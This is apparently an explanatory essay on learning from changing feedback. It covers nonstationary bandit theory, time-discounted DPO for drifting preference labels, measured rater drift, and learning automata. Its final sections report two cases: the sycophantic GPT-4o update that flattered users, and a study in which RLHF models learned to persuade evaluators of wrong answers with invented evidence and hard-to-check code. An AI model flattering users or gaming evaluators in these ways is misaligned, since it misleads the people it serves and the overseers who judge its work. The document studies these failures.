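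Oommen and Rueda developed estimators of this kind and called them "weak" because they converge only in a weak sense. The estimate is right on average but keeps fluctuating, however long the teacher stays the same. With a weight of 5%, the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell 55% from 45%. A weight of 1% reduces this to 3.5 points, but the estimate then takes about 69 replies to get halfway to a new value. Mackie describes the same trade-off in an electronic circuit for estimating probabilities, where a small counter responds quickly and a large one gives a steadier reading.

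### The price of keeping up

A learner whose teacher changes must decide how much to forget and how often to recheck answers that used to be worse. Later researchers studied these decisions as nonstationary bandit problems, modelled on a gambler choosing among slot machines whose odds can change. They measure success by dynamic regret, the reward a learner misses compared with always giving the answer that is best at each moment.

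Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, started from a method known as UCB. For each answer, it adds a bonus to the average reward so far and gives the answer with the highest total. The bonus is larger for answers the learner has tried less, so uncertainty leads it to explore. Their sliding-window version uses only the last τ steps:

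score = average reward in the window + √(ξ log τ / tries in the window)

where ξ is a constant of about one half. If the learner neglects an answer, its old tries drop out of the window, its bonus grows and the learner eventually tries it again. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed earlier, lets old replies fade gradually instead.

Garivier and Moulines proved bounds for teachers who change abruptly and stay constant in between. If there are Υ changes in T steps and the learner has the right settings, its regret grows no faster than

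√(ΥT log T) for the sliding window, and √(ΥT) log T for discounting

For a fixed number of changes, regret therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, T. With a hundred times as many steps, regret is a little over ten times as large, so the average regret per step tends to zero. They also proved that no method can guarantee growth slower than √T.

The proof of that lower limit puts a price on confidence. Roughly, it shows that

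(regret if nothing changes) × (regret if something changes) ≥ constant × T

Ordinary UCB has a regret of only about log T with a stationary teacher, because it almost stops trying the worse answers. Over T steps, it tries each of them only about log T times, so the gaps between tries are around T/log T steps. If one of these answers becomes the best during a gap, the learner won't detect the change until the gap ends. Its regret with a changing teacher can therefore be as large as T/log T, which is nearly proportional to T. Any learner that does equally well with stationary teachers can lose as much when the teacher changes.

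In one of their simulations, ordinary UCB was slow to recover after a good answer got worse. Three answers had reward probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third answer's probability was 0.9 between steps 3,000 and 5,000. UCB detected the rise quickly because it had tried the third answer so little that the answer's bonus was still large. After the probability fell back to 0.4, UCB took a very long time to return to the first answer. It had tried the third answer about 2,000 times at 0.9, and ignoring the bonuses, it would need about 8,000 more tries at 0.4 to bring that answer's average down to 0.5. The discounted and sliding-window versions returned to the first answer much sooner.

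### Many small changes

Counting changes doesn't work well for a teacher whose opinions drift a little at every step. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) instead measures the total amount of change, by adding up the largest change in any answer's expected reward at each step. The changes can be sudden or gradual, as long as the total stays within a variation budget, V. A swap between 55% and 45% adds 0.1 to the total.

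For K answers, they prove that the best achievable regret in the worst case grows as

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. If V is fixed, 1,000 times as many steps cost 100 times as much regret. This is worse than the square root of time, because a fixed budget still allows a very large number of small changes.

The lower limit comes from considering a teacher who divides the T steps into batches of length Δ. In each batch, one randomly chosen answer is better than the rest by about 1/√Δ. This advantage is too small for any learner to identify reliably within Δ steps, and what it learns in one batch is useless in the next. The learner therefore loses about √Δ per batch, or T/√Δ in total. Shorter batches increase the total loss, but they use up the budget faster, since each new batch uses about 1/√Δ of it. The shortest batches the budget V allows have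 a length of about (T/V)^(2/3), which makes the total loss about V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Their method for reaching this limit combines the two remedies from 1974. It runs an algorithm called Exp3, which multiplies up the weights of rewarded answers but gives every answer a minimum probability, and it restarts Exp3 from equal weights at regular intervals. The best interval is about

(K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

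In simulations with two answers and a budget of 3, regret grew as about T^0.70, close to the predicted two-thirds power. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) later showed that UCB can achieve the best possible growth rate under a variation budget if it forgets old data through resets, a sliding window or discounting. The choice of method therefore matters less than how fast the learner forgets.

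These rates all assume that change becomes rarer over time. If a teacher keeps changing at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the lowest regret that any method can guarantee. The learner then loses a fixed amount per step indefinitely. If raters' opinions never stop shifting, a developer can hope for a model that tracks them with a small error, but not for one that converges.

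The formulas can also guarantee very little over realistic periods. For the teacher who swaps between 55% and 45% every 1,000 steps for 100,000 steps, V is about 10 and the recommended interval between restarts is about 520 steps. The bound on regret is about 5,200 times a constant that Besbes and colleagues don't specify, while choosing at random would give a regret of only 5,000.

### When nobody knows the speed of change

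Setting up these methods requires knowing in advance how much the teacher will change. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines set the window to 2√(T log T/Υ), where T is the number of steps and Υ is the number of changes. The method of Besbes and colleagues requires the number of steps and the variation budget. A developer might know how long training will last, but would rarely know how often raters will change their minds.

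Even with the right number of changes, the formula may give a poor window. For 100 swaps in 100,000 steps, it gives about 215 steps. If the learner divides those steps equally between two answers, each has a bonus of about 0.16, larger than the 0.1 difference the learner must detect. The formula leaves out how close the answers are, although the constants in the bound depend heavily on it.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that this is a general weakness of sliding-window UCB. Even if the teacher changes at most once, no window length gives the best possible growth rate in the worst case. Roughly, a learner with a window of τ steps can lose about T/√τ by repeatedly forgetting which of two similar answers is better, and about τ by relying on old replies after a change. No window keeps both losses down to √T, because the first requires a window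 of about T steps and the second requires one no longer than about √T. Garivier and Moulines' better rate doesn't contradict this, because they hold the difference between the answers fixed while T grows.

When the speed of change is unknown, one option is to run several copies of a learner with different memory lengths and have another learner choose among them, much as the upper automaton chooses the length of a cycle. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) tested a method of this type with a variation budget that grew over time, and the method had much smaller regret than sliding-window UCB. But *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) points out that this approach does not reach the best rates when the learner gets feedback only on the answer it gave, as automata do.

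That paper presents a method that does reach them. Without knowing the number of changes L or their total size V, it achieves whichever of these is smaller:

√(LT) or V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T

A learner therefore doesn't have to be set in advance for either a few large changes or many small ones. For ordinary bandits, *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (2019) had already given an algorithm that achieves optimal rates without such settings, even when the best answer depends on the question.

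Rates describe what happens as T grows but omit constants that may be large. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) examines feasibility in practice, with experiments of 1,000 to 100,000 steps. In the example with 100 swaps in 100,000 steps, √(LT) is about 3,200, which is below the 5,000 for guessing, but a constant factor of 2 would cancel the advantage.

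Many changes also do no harm, as Baba and Sawaragi's condition already implied. A teacher who grows stricter every week uses up the variation budget and adds to the number of changes, even if the best answer is always the same. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, count only the number of times S that the best answer itself changes. Apart from logarithmic factors, their method has a regret of at most about

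√(KT(S + 1))

and it doesn't need to know S in advance. If the teacher's standards shift every week for years but the favourite never changes, S is zero, and the bound is the same as for a teacher who never changes at all.

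## Preference data that goes out of date

Raters can change their minds too. Developers may use DPO labels collected over several years, and some may record preferences that people no longer hold.

Suppose raters preferred response A to response B 90% of the time for 80 weeks, then only 10% of the time for the next 20 weeks. With the same number of labels each week, A wins 74% of them, and DPO trains the model to favour A. Random flips in 20% of labels would turn a steady 90% preference into the same 74%. A developer who mistook the newer labels for random flips and used robust DPO would end up with a model that prefers A 90% of the time, although raters now prefer B 90% of the time.

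### Giving older labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to changing preferences. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on the time t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(s(A, t) − s(B, t))

Fitting separate scores for every week would leave few labels for each. NS-DPO instead estimates only the scores at the present time T, and treats older labels as weaker evidence about them. Each label adds this amount to the training loss:

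−γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(s(preferred, T) − s(rejected, T))

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1, those from the step before have a weight of γ, then γ², and so on. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. As in ordinary DPO, the language model's probabilities replace the scores.

The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a natural measure of the method's memory. At γ = 0.95 the memory is 20 steps, and a label loses half its weight in about 14. At γ = 0.99 the memory is 100 steps, and a label takes about 69 to lose half its weight. In the example with 100 weeks of labels, this makes a large difference:

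| γ | Memory | Weight on the last 20 weeks | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | no limit | 20% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 29% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 65% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | 88% | 20% |

The correct figure is 10%. A shorter memory brings the estimate closer to this but increases random error. If preferences had never changed, the estimate at γ = 0.95 would be about as noisy as one from 39 weeks of equally weighted labels, and the estimate at γ = 0.9 would be about as noisy as one from 19 weeks.

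This arithmetic assumes that old and new labels conflict on the same pair. In practice most pairs have a single label, and old and new labels conflict through the weights that all prompts share. A large model trained long enough to memorise every label would fit the outdated ones too, because a small γ weakens the push towards an old label without reversing it.

### The guarantee

Son and colleagues measure error as the expected reward the trained model misses, by the standards of time T, compared with the ideal model for the RLHF objective. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on this error is a constant times

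d × √B / n^(1/4)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of labels and B limits the total drift, meaning the sum of all the changes in the ideal parameters from one step to the next. Four times as much drift doubles the bound, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels. With stationary preferences, standard methods for fixed datasets need only four times as many.

The proof divides the error into a learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and a tracking error, which comes from labels that reflect earlier preferences. A longer memory reduces the first and increases the second. The theorem balances them with

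γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

so more drift calls for a shorter memory.

Several assumptions limit what this means for real training:

- Every label needs a timestamp, and every time step needs roughly the same number of labels. More labels therefore means a longer record, not more raters per week.
- The developer must know B in advance, though its value depends on the very changes that the method is meant to handle.
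- The model must be linear and the starting model's responses varied, in the same sense as in the theory of robust DPO.

If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, the total drift B grows in proportion to n, and the bound grows as labels accumulate. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n.

The theorem also can't be right as stated. Its limit on drift allows one large reversal between the last label and time T. Every label would then reflect the old preference, and no amount of data could reveal the new one, yet the bound still falls towards zero as n grows. The problem appears to be a step in the proof that replaces a sum over all time steps with a sum over only the steps after each change, which understates the effect of late changes. A similar result is plausible if preferences change little over a final stretch of data about as long as the method's memory.

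Even a perfect version of the guarantee would cover only preferences at time T. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) discusses work by Carroll and colleagues showing that when preferences change, each alignment method implicitly favours those held at a particular time. NS-DPO favours those at the end of the dataset. That makes sense if people have learned something new, but less sense if the labels end during a brief controversy. If the method gave little weight to labels more than two days old, a dataset that ended on a Sunday would train the model mainly on weekend standards. Son and colleagues mention that developers could choose a different target date and give less weight to labels the further they fall before or after it.

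### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that matched the theory, with eight parameters and 20 labels at each of 100 time steps. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. The total drift was about 3.1, so the recommended γ under the theorem was about 0.94. Accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value hardly mattered. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding-window version did equally well in the end with a window of 33 steps, but it was more sensitive to the choice of window length.

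They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, on three datasets with simulated drift. They measured how often each trained model's implied scores ranked a new pair of responses in the order that was correct at the end of the period.

The first dataset used survey answers from different countries. Over the 100 steps, the preferences shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 reached accuracy above 60%, while ordinary DPO and a related method, IPO, reached about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, didn't help much.

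In the second dataset, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and another supplied them after it. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the methods without discounting. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, it did about as well as DPO. The third dataset moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO led by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. But for this dataset, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the time of the change (0.91 for a change at step 51, for example), and a developer would rarely know when the change happened.

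NS-DPO also matched DPO on a dataset with no drift, and Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm when drift is absent or small. That was one test with plenty of data. With γ = 0.95 over 100 steps, NS-DPO's weighting makes 10,000 labels about as informative as 3,900 equally weighted ones, so it might do worse than DPO on a smaller dataset with little or no drift.

### How much real preferences change

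These simulations reversed preferences on at least half of all pairs in the second dataset. Is real drift anything like that?

The best measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and choose a winner, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

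Voters' preferences between models were much more stable. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend over more than seven months, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the change. The share had fallen by up to 9 points in 2023, but those months had few votes and models. On the whole, Arena's voters resemble a teacher who becomes stricter but keeps the same preferences.

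This kind of drift does little harm to labels that record only which response is better, because lowering both responses' scores equally leaves their difference unchanged. It matters more for labels that record whether a response is acceptable. Chen and colleagues point out that a response raters accepted in 2023 was more likely to be rejected in 2024, so developers who pool such labels mix different standards. They could correct for this by having raters keep judging a few unchanged models. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate the monthly shift and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

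Arena's overall results could still hide reversals on particular questions, since opposite changes in individual pairs can cancel out in a pooled share. Changes in the public rankings are poor evidence of such reversals, because they can result from very small changes in the data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing only 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank highest.

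### A change of taste or a change of raters

Labels can also drift because the mix of raters changes, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose one group of raters prefers A 90% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the labels one year and 40% the next, the overall preference for A falls from 76% to 48%. NS-DPO would adapt to this change just as it would to a change in taste. That makes sense if the model's users have changed in the same way, but not if the developer has only switched to a contractor with different raters.

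Chen and colleagues found evidence of both sources. Votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the trend didn't come only from new voters replacing old ones. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Network addresses are the closest thing to rater identities in the data, though more than one person can share an address.

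*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the questions changed as well, with mathematics, coding and longer conversations making up a growing share of Arena's prompts. Controlling for the recorded features of prompts and conversations lowered Chen and colleagues' estimate only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. They think that better models raised people's expectations, but the models improved so steadily that this effect can't be distinguished in the data from other changes over the same months.

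People's preferences can change quickly after life events. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences, such as food, planning and taking risks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect before each event, and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. This figure includes any changes that would have happened without the event. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble the people who produce preference labels, although they weren't judging chatbot responses.

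Raters' ordinary inconsistency makes lasting change in their preferences hard to detect. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their choices after three days, so labels collected a year apart could differ on about a third of pairs without any lasting change in preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator in PRISM, another preference dataset, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated.

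Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate real change from noise by repeating the kidney-patient comparisons with more people. Their 404 participants completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over later questions, which suggests real change as well as noise.

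But developers may not want to follow even a real change. Some participants considered fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or just been tired. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight if the change is legitimate and using noise-robust training if it is arbitrary, but they conclude that choices alone often can't show which it is. Developers would also need to know people's reasons for their choices.

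There is little evidence about drift in the labels that developers train on. Arena's data come from volunteers and end in August 2024, and the two survey studies lasted only weeks and didn't concern chatbots. None of these studies measured the effect of a developer changing its instructions to raters, which could suddenly reverse many preferences. Nothing in them suggests reversals as large as the strongest that Son and colleagues simulated, but such reversals could occur on particular topics.

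### After training ends

Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed while people's preferences continue to change. NS-DPO makes the model more up to date at the start, but the model still goes out of date afterwards. Suppose a new model ranks every pair of responses correctly, and each month people's preferences reverse on a random 1% of pairs. The model will rank about 11% of pairs wrongly after a year and 19% after two.

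Retraining from scratch on fresh labels works like resetting a learning automaton. In this example, retraining once a year keeps the average error at about 5%, and retraining every three months keeps it at about 1%. More frequent retraining costs more and leaves less time to collect new labels for each run. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, says that standard RLHF can include later updates only by rerunning the whole process, which becomes impractical when developers need to make specific corrections.

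Continuing from the existing model takes less compute but doesn't fully remove the old preferences, because the penalty for departing from the starting model now favors them. Suppose raters prefer B 90% of the time and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the exact solution gives B about 99%. If earlier training left A at 99%, the same labels raise B from 1% to only about 45%.

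Yet developers usually want to keep much of what the model learned before. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines how later rounds of DPO can change or degrade behaviour learned in earlier rounds, and *LifeAlign* (2025) tries to prevent such losses by storing a compressed memory of earlier preferences. The survey describes a general objective that combines the loss on current labels with a penalty for departing from earlier aligned models, and optionally a memory of old preferences. The penalty can't by itself distinguish a safety rule worth keeping from an outdated preference, so someone has to decide which old behaviour to protect.

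A model with fixed weights can still adapt to information in its prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes reward models that adjust to new raters after seeing a few of their choices. Otherwise, a reward model's scores are unreliable for unfamiliar preferences until developers retrain it. Language models don't yet adapt well to individual users. Li and colleagues gave 25 models six months of simulated conversations in which users mentioned life events without stating how their preferences had changed. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model got 52.8% of the questions right, on a test that excluded easy ones. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points, so they could use the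 new preference but often failed to infer it.

### Learning from new comparisons

If developers keep collecting comparisons and updating the model, the feedback loop returns, and with it the theory of changing teachers. The closest match is the duelling bandit, a learner that picks two options at each step and hears only which one won. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove that its regret with K options over T steps can be kept to about

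√(SKT) or (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where S is the number of switches in the underlying preferences and V is their total variation. These are essentially the rates for a learner that hears approval or disapproval of single answers, so learning from comparisons doesn't make it fundamentally harder to keep up with change.

*ANACONDA* (2022) criticizes earlier algorithms for requiring the amount of change to be specified in advance, and develops an adaptive algorithm. The new algorithm is also meant to avoid losing performance because of irrelevant changes, such as two poor options swapping ranks.

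A language model has too many possible responses for these bounds to be useful. When K is about 10⁵¹, as for ten-token responses, both bounds are far larger than T for any realistic amount of training. Learners can avoid this by describing the options with a limited number of features. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) gives a bound for a learner of this kind that recommends items to users. The bound includes a length H that acts like a memory. A larger H increases the loss from drift but reduces the loss from having too little data.

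Most guarantees for online RLHF assume that preferences stay fixed. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. Both results assume a single underlying preference, so neither bounds regret if raters change their minds.

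*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows the feedback to vary more. Several sources can depart from an ideal set of preferences, in ways that change during training, as long as their total departure stays within a limit. The ideal stays fixed, so the result covers raters who stray from a constant standard but does not cover people whose standard has changed.

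## A teacher influenced by the learner

A telephone exchange can often send a call along any of several lines. As it sends more calls along one line, that line gets busier and calls on it fail more often. Suppose a learning automaton picks the lines and treats each failed call as disapproval. Its choices then change the penalty probabilities, whereas the teachers described so far changed independently of what the learner did.

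People can respond in the same way. *Adaptive control of communication networks using learning automata* (Chrystall, 1982) gives the example of an automaton that assigns jobs to two workers. Whichever worker gets most of the jobs tires and starts doing them badly, while the other stays rested and does better.

### Lines that get busier

*Application of Learning Automata to Telephone Traffic Routing and Control* (Narendra, Wright and Mason, 1977) used simulations of simple telephone networks to compare automata with the fixed routing rules then in use. The automata blocked significantly fewer calls when one part of the network was overloaded and another had spare capacity. *On the behavior of a learning automaton in a changing environment* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1980) proposed two models of a teacher who reacts to the learner. In these models no single answer is best, so the learner has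 to keep using all the answers.

Srikantakumar and Narendra extended the theory in 1982. Baba lists the conditions they placed on the penalty probabilities:

- Each cᵢ is a continuous function of the learner's answer probabilities.
- cᵢ rises when the learner gives answer i more often (∂cᵢ/∂pᵢ > 0).
- cᵢ depends much more on pᵢ than on the probability of any other answer (∂cᵢ/∂pᵢ ≫ ∂cᵢ/∂pⱼ).

Take two lines, and let each line's penalty probability depend only on its own share of the calls. The update rules are the same as before, so the expected changes in p₁ have the same form:

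reward–inaction: a p₁p₂(c₂ − c₁)

reward–penalty: a(c₂p₂ − c₁p₁)

Because c₁ and c₂ now change, reward–inaction has a balance point at which the learner still chooses both actions, where c₁ = c₂. Reward–penalty still balances where p₁c₁ = p₂c₂.

Both balance points are stable. If the learner sends too many calls along line 1, c₁ rises and c₂ falls, which makes the expected change in p₁ negative and brings the learner back toward balance. Each rule has at most one balance point, because c₁ and p₁c₁ rise with p₁ while c₂ and p₂c₂ fall.

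In one of Chrystall's simulations, each line blocks a larger fraction of its calls as its share of the calls grows. Line 1 blocks a fraction c₁ = 0.2p₁ and line 2 blocks a fraction c₂ = 0.875p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the lines' shares of the calls. Reward–inaction balances when line 1 gets 81.4% of the calls, and each line then blocks 16.3% of the calls it gets. Reward–penalty balances when line 1 gets 67.7%. Line 1 then blocks 13.5% of its calls and line 2 blocks 28.3%, so 18.3% of all calls are blocked. Choosing lines at random would block 26.9%.

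Reward–inaction achieves the lowest possible average penalty in this example, but only because the two penalty functions have the same shape. Suppose line 1 is busy with other traffic, so that c₁ = 0.45 + 0.05p₁, while c₂ = 0.5p₂. Reward–inaction then sends 91% of calls along line 2, and both lines block about 45%. Choosing a line at random for each call would split the calls evenly and block only 36%. The learner does worse because it responds to whether its own call got through and ignores how much each call on line 2 makes the others more likely to be blocked.

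Reward–inaction can also lock in on one line, and with a fixed step size it eventually does. Smaller steps delay this exponentially. The danger disappears if a line that carries every call blocks all of them, as Vasilakos (1990) assumes in *On the behaviour of learning algorithms in a changing environment*.

Vasilakos also gave the lines a memory, because a queue takes time to build up and clear:

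cᵢ(n+1) = k cᵢ(n) + (1 − k) φᵢ(pᵢ(n))

Here φᵢ is the level the penalty would eventually reach if the learner's choices stayed the same, and k sets how slowly it gets there. Vasilakos proved that, for small enough steps, reward–penalty ends up close to the point where the products are equal. In a simulated data network, with delay as the penalty, the products were 0.545 and 0.552.

Old information caused more trouble for a simpler method, which always chose the line with the shortest queue. With fresh information, its average delay was 1.01, compared with 1.10 for reward–penalty. When the information arrived late and less often, its delay rose to 1.52, while reward–penalty's was 1.18. The simpler method probably sent too much traffic to whichever line had been free a moment earlier.

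### A teacher who likes what is familiar

Now suppose the teacher comes to like whatever they see often. Let p be the probability that the learner gives answer 1, and let the reward probabilities be

d₁ = 0.50 + 0.20p

d₂ = 0.55 + 0.20(1 − p)

When the learner gives both answers equally often, the teacher approves of answer 1 60% of the time and answer 2 65% of the time. Answer 2 is therefore better at equal exposure. But the difference depends on p:

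d₁ − d₂ = 0.4p − 0.25

Under reward–inaction, the expected change in p is a p(1 − p)(0.4p − 0.25), which is positive when p exceeds 0.625. A learner above 62.5% therefore drifts towards answer 1, and one below drifts towards answer 2. At exactly 62.5% the expected change is zero, but any small deviation grows.

The diffusion approximation gives the chance that the learner settles on answer 1:

| Starting probability of answer 1 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.005 |
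|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 2% |
| 62.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 75% | 76% | 98% |

With a stationary teacher, smaller steps make the learner more likely to settle on the better answer. With this teacher, they make the learner follow the average path more closely, so a learner that starts at 75% is more likely to end up with answer 1. No step size makes it ε-optimal from that start. A language model's strong starting preferences could have the same effect.

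The mistake is hard to see after training. When the learner always gives answer 1, the teacher approves 70% of the time and would approve of answer 2 only 55% of the time, so a developer who compared the two answers then would conclude that training had found the better one. But if the learner had settled on answer 2 instead, the teacher would approve 75% of the time.

Reward–penalty avoids this problem. Its expected change is a(0.25 − 0.55p), so from any starting point it moves towards giving answer 1 about 45% of the time. As usual, the drawback is that it never settles on the better answer.

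The trap exists only when familiarity outweighs quality. If the 0.20 in both formulas were below 0.05, answer 2 would win from every starting point.

Some people are more like a telephone line than this teacher, in that they tire of a habit the more they meet it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people who noticed a chatbot's flattery and then stopped conversing with it, using it only for practical tasks. But if such people also stop rating responses, the ratings can become more favorable to flattery. Suppose 40 users out of 100 like flattery and 60 don't. If half of those who dislike it stop rating, approval rises from 40% to 57%, although nobody has changed their mind.

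### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the version within days.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

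Changing the weights on a teacher's signals can reverse which response it scores higher. Suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the frank response leads by 0.2 − 0.6w. The flattering response scores higher once w exceeds one third, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's accounts do not include the actual weights.

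Several checks failed to stop the release. The model generally did well on OpenAI's behaviour tests, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the positive results, and it launched the model.

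The user trial was a weak check on this problem. OpenAI describes such trials as using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. They therefore rely partly on the same kind of feedback that the update added to training. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that measures user ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it also promised to test for sycophancy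 before each launch and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch.

The teacher changed here because OpenAI changed the mix of signals, and the model's behaviour changed with it. Neither account contains evidence that users came to like flattery more as they saw more of it. A self-reinforcing loop would also require ratings of the model's own responses to feed into another round of training, which probably never happened because the model was in use so briefly. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the rating signal removed, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

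### Answers that raters misjudge more often

A learner can also make its teacher less accurate without changing the teacher, by moving towards answers that the teacher misjudges. Wen and colleagues measured how far their evaluators' accuracy fell during training, and on one task the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right.

The study used reading questions with two possible answers and a programming task. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge each of the model's answers, which came with an argument. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

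Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded code only for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how people checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
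|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

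The arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more believable. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. So the likely cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

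These evaluators took no part in the training, which used stand-ins for human judgement, but what worked on the stand-ins also worked on them. As with a faulty checker, a false-positive rate measured before training can underestimate the rate afterwards.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's responses got the evaluator's top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, vague wording increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. Unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements each increased by about 4%.

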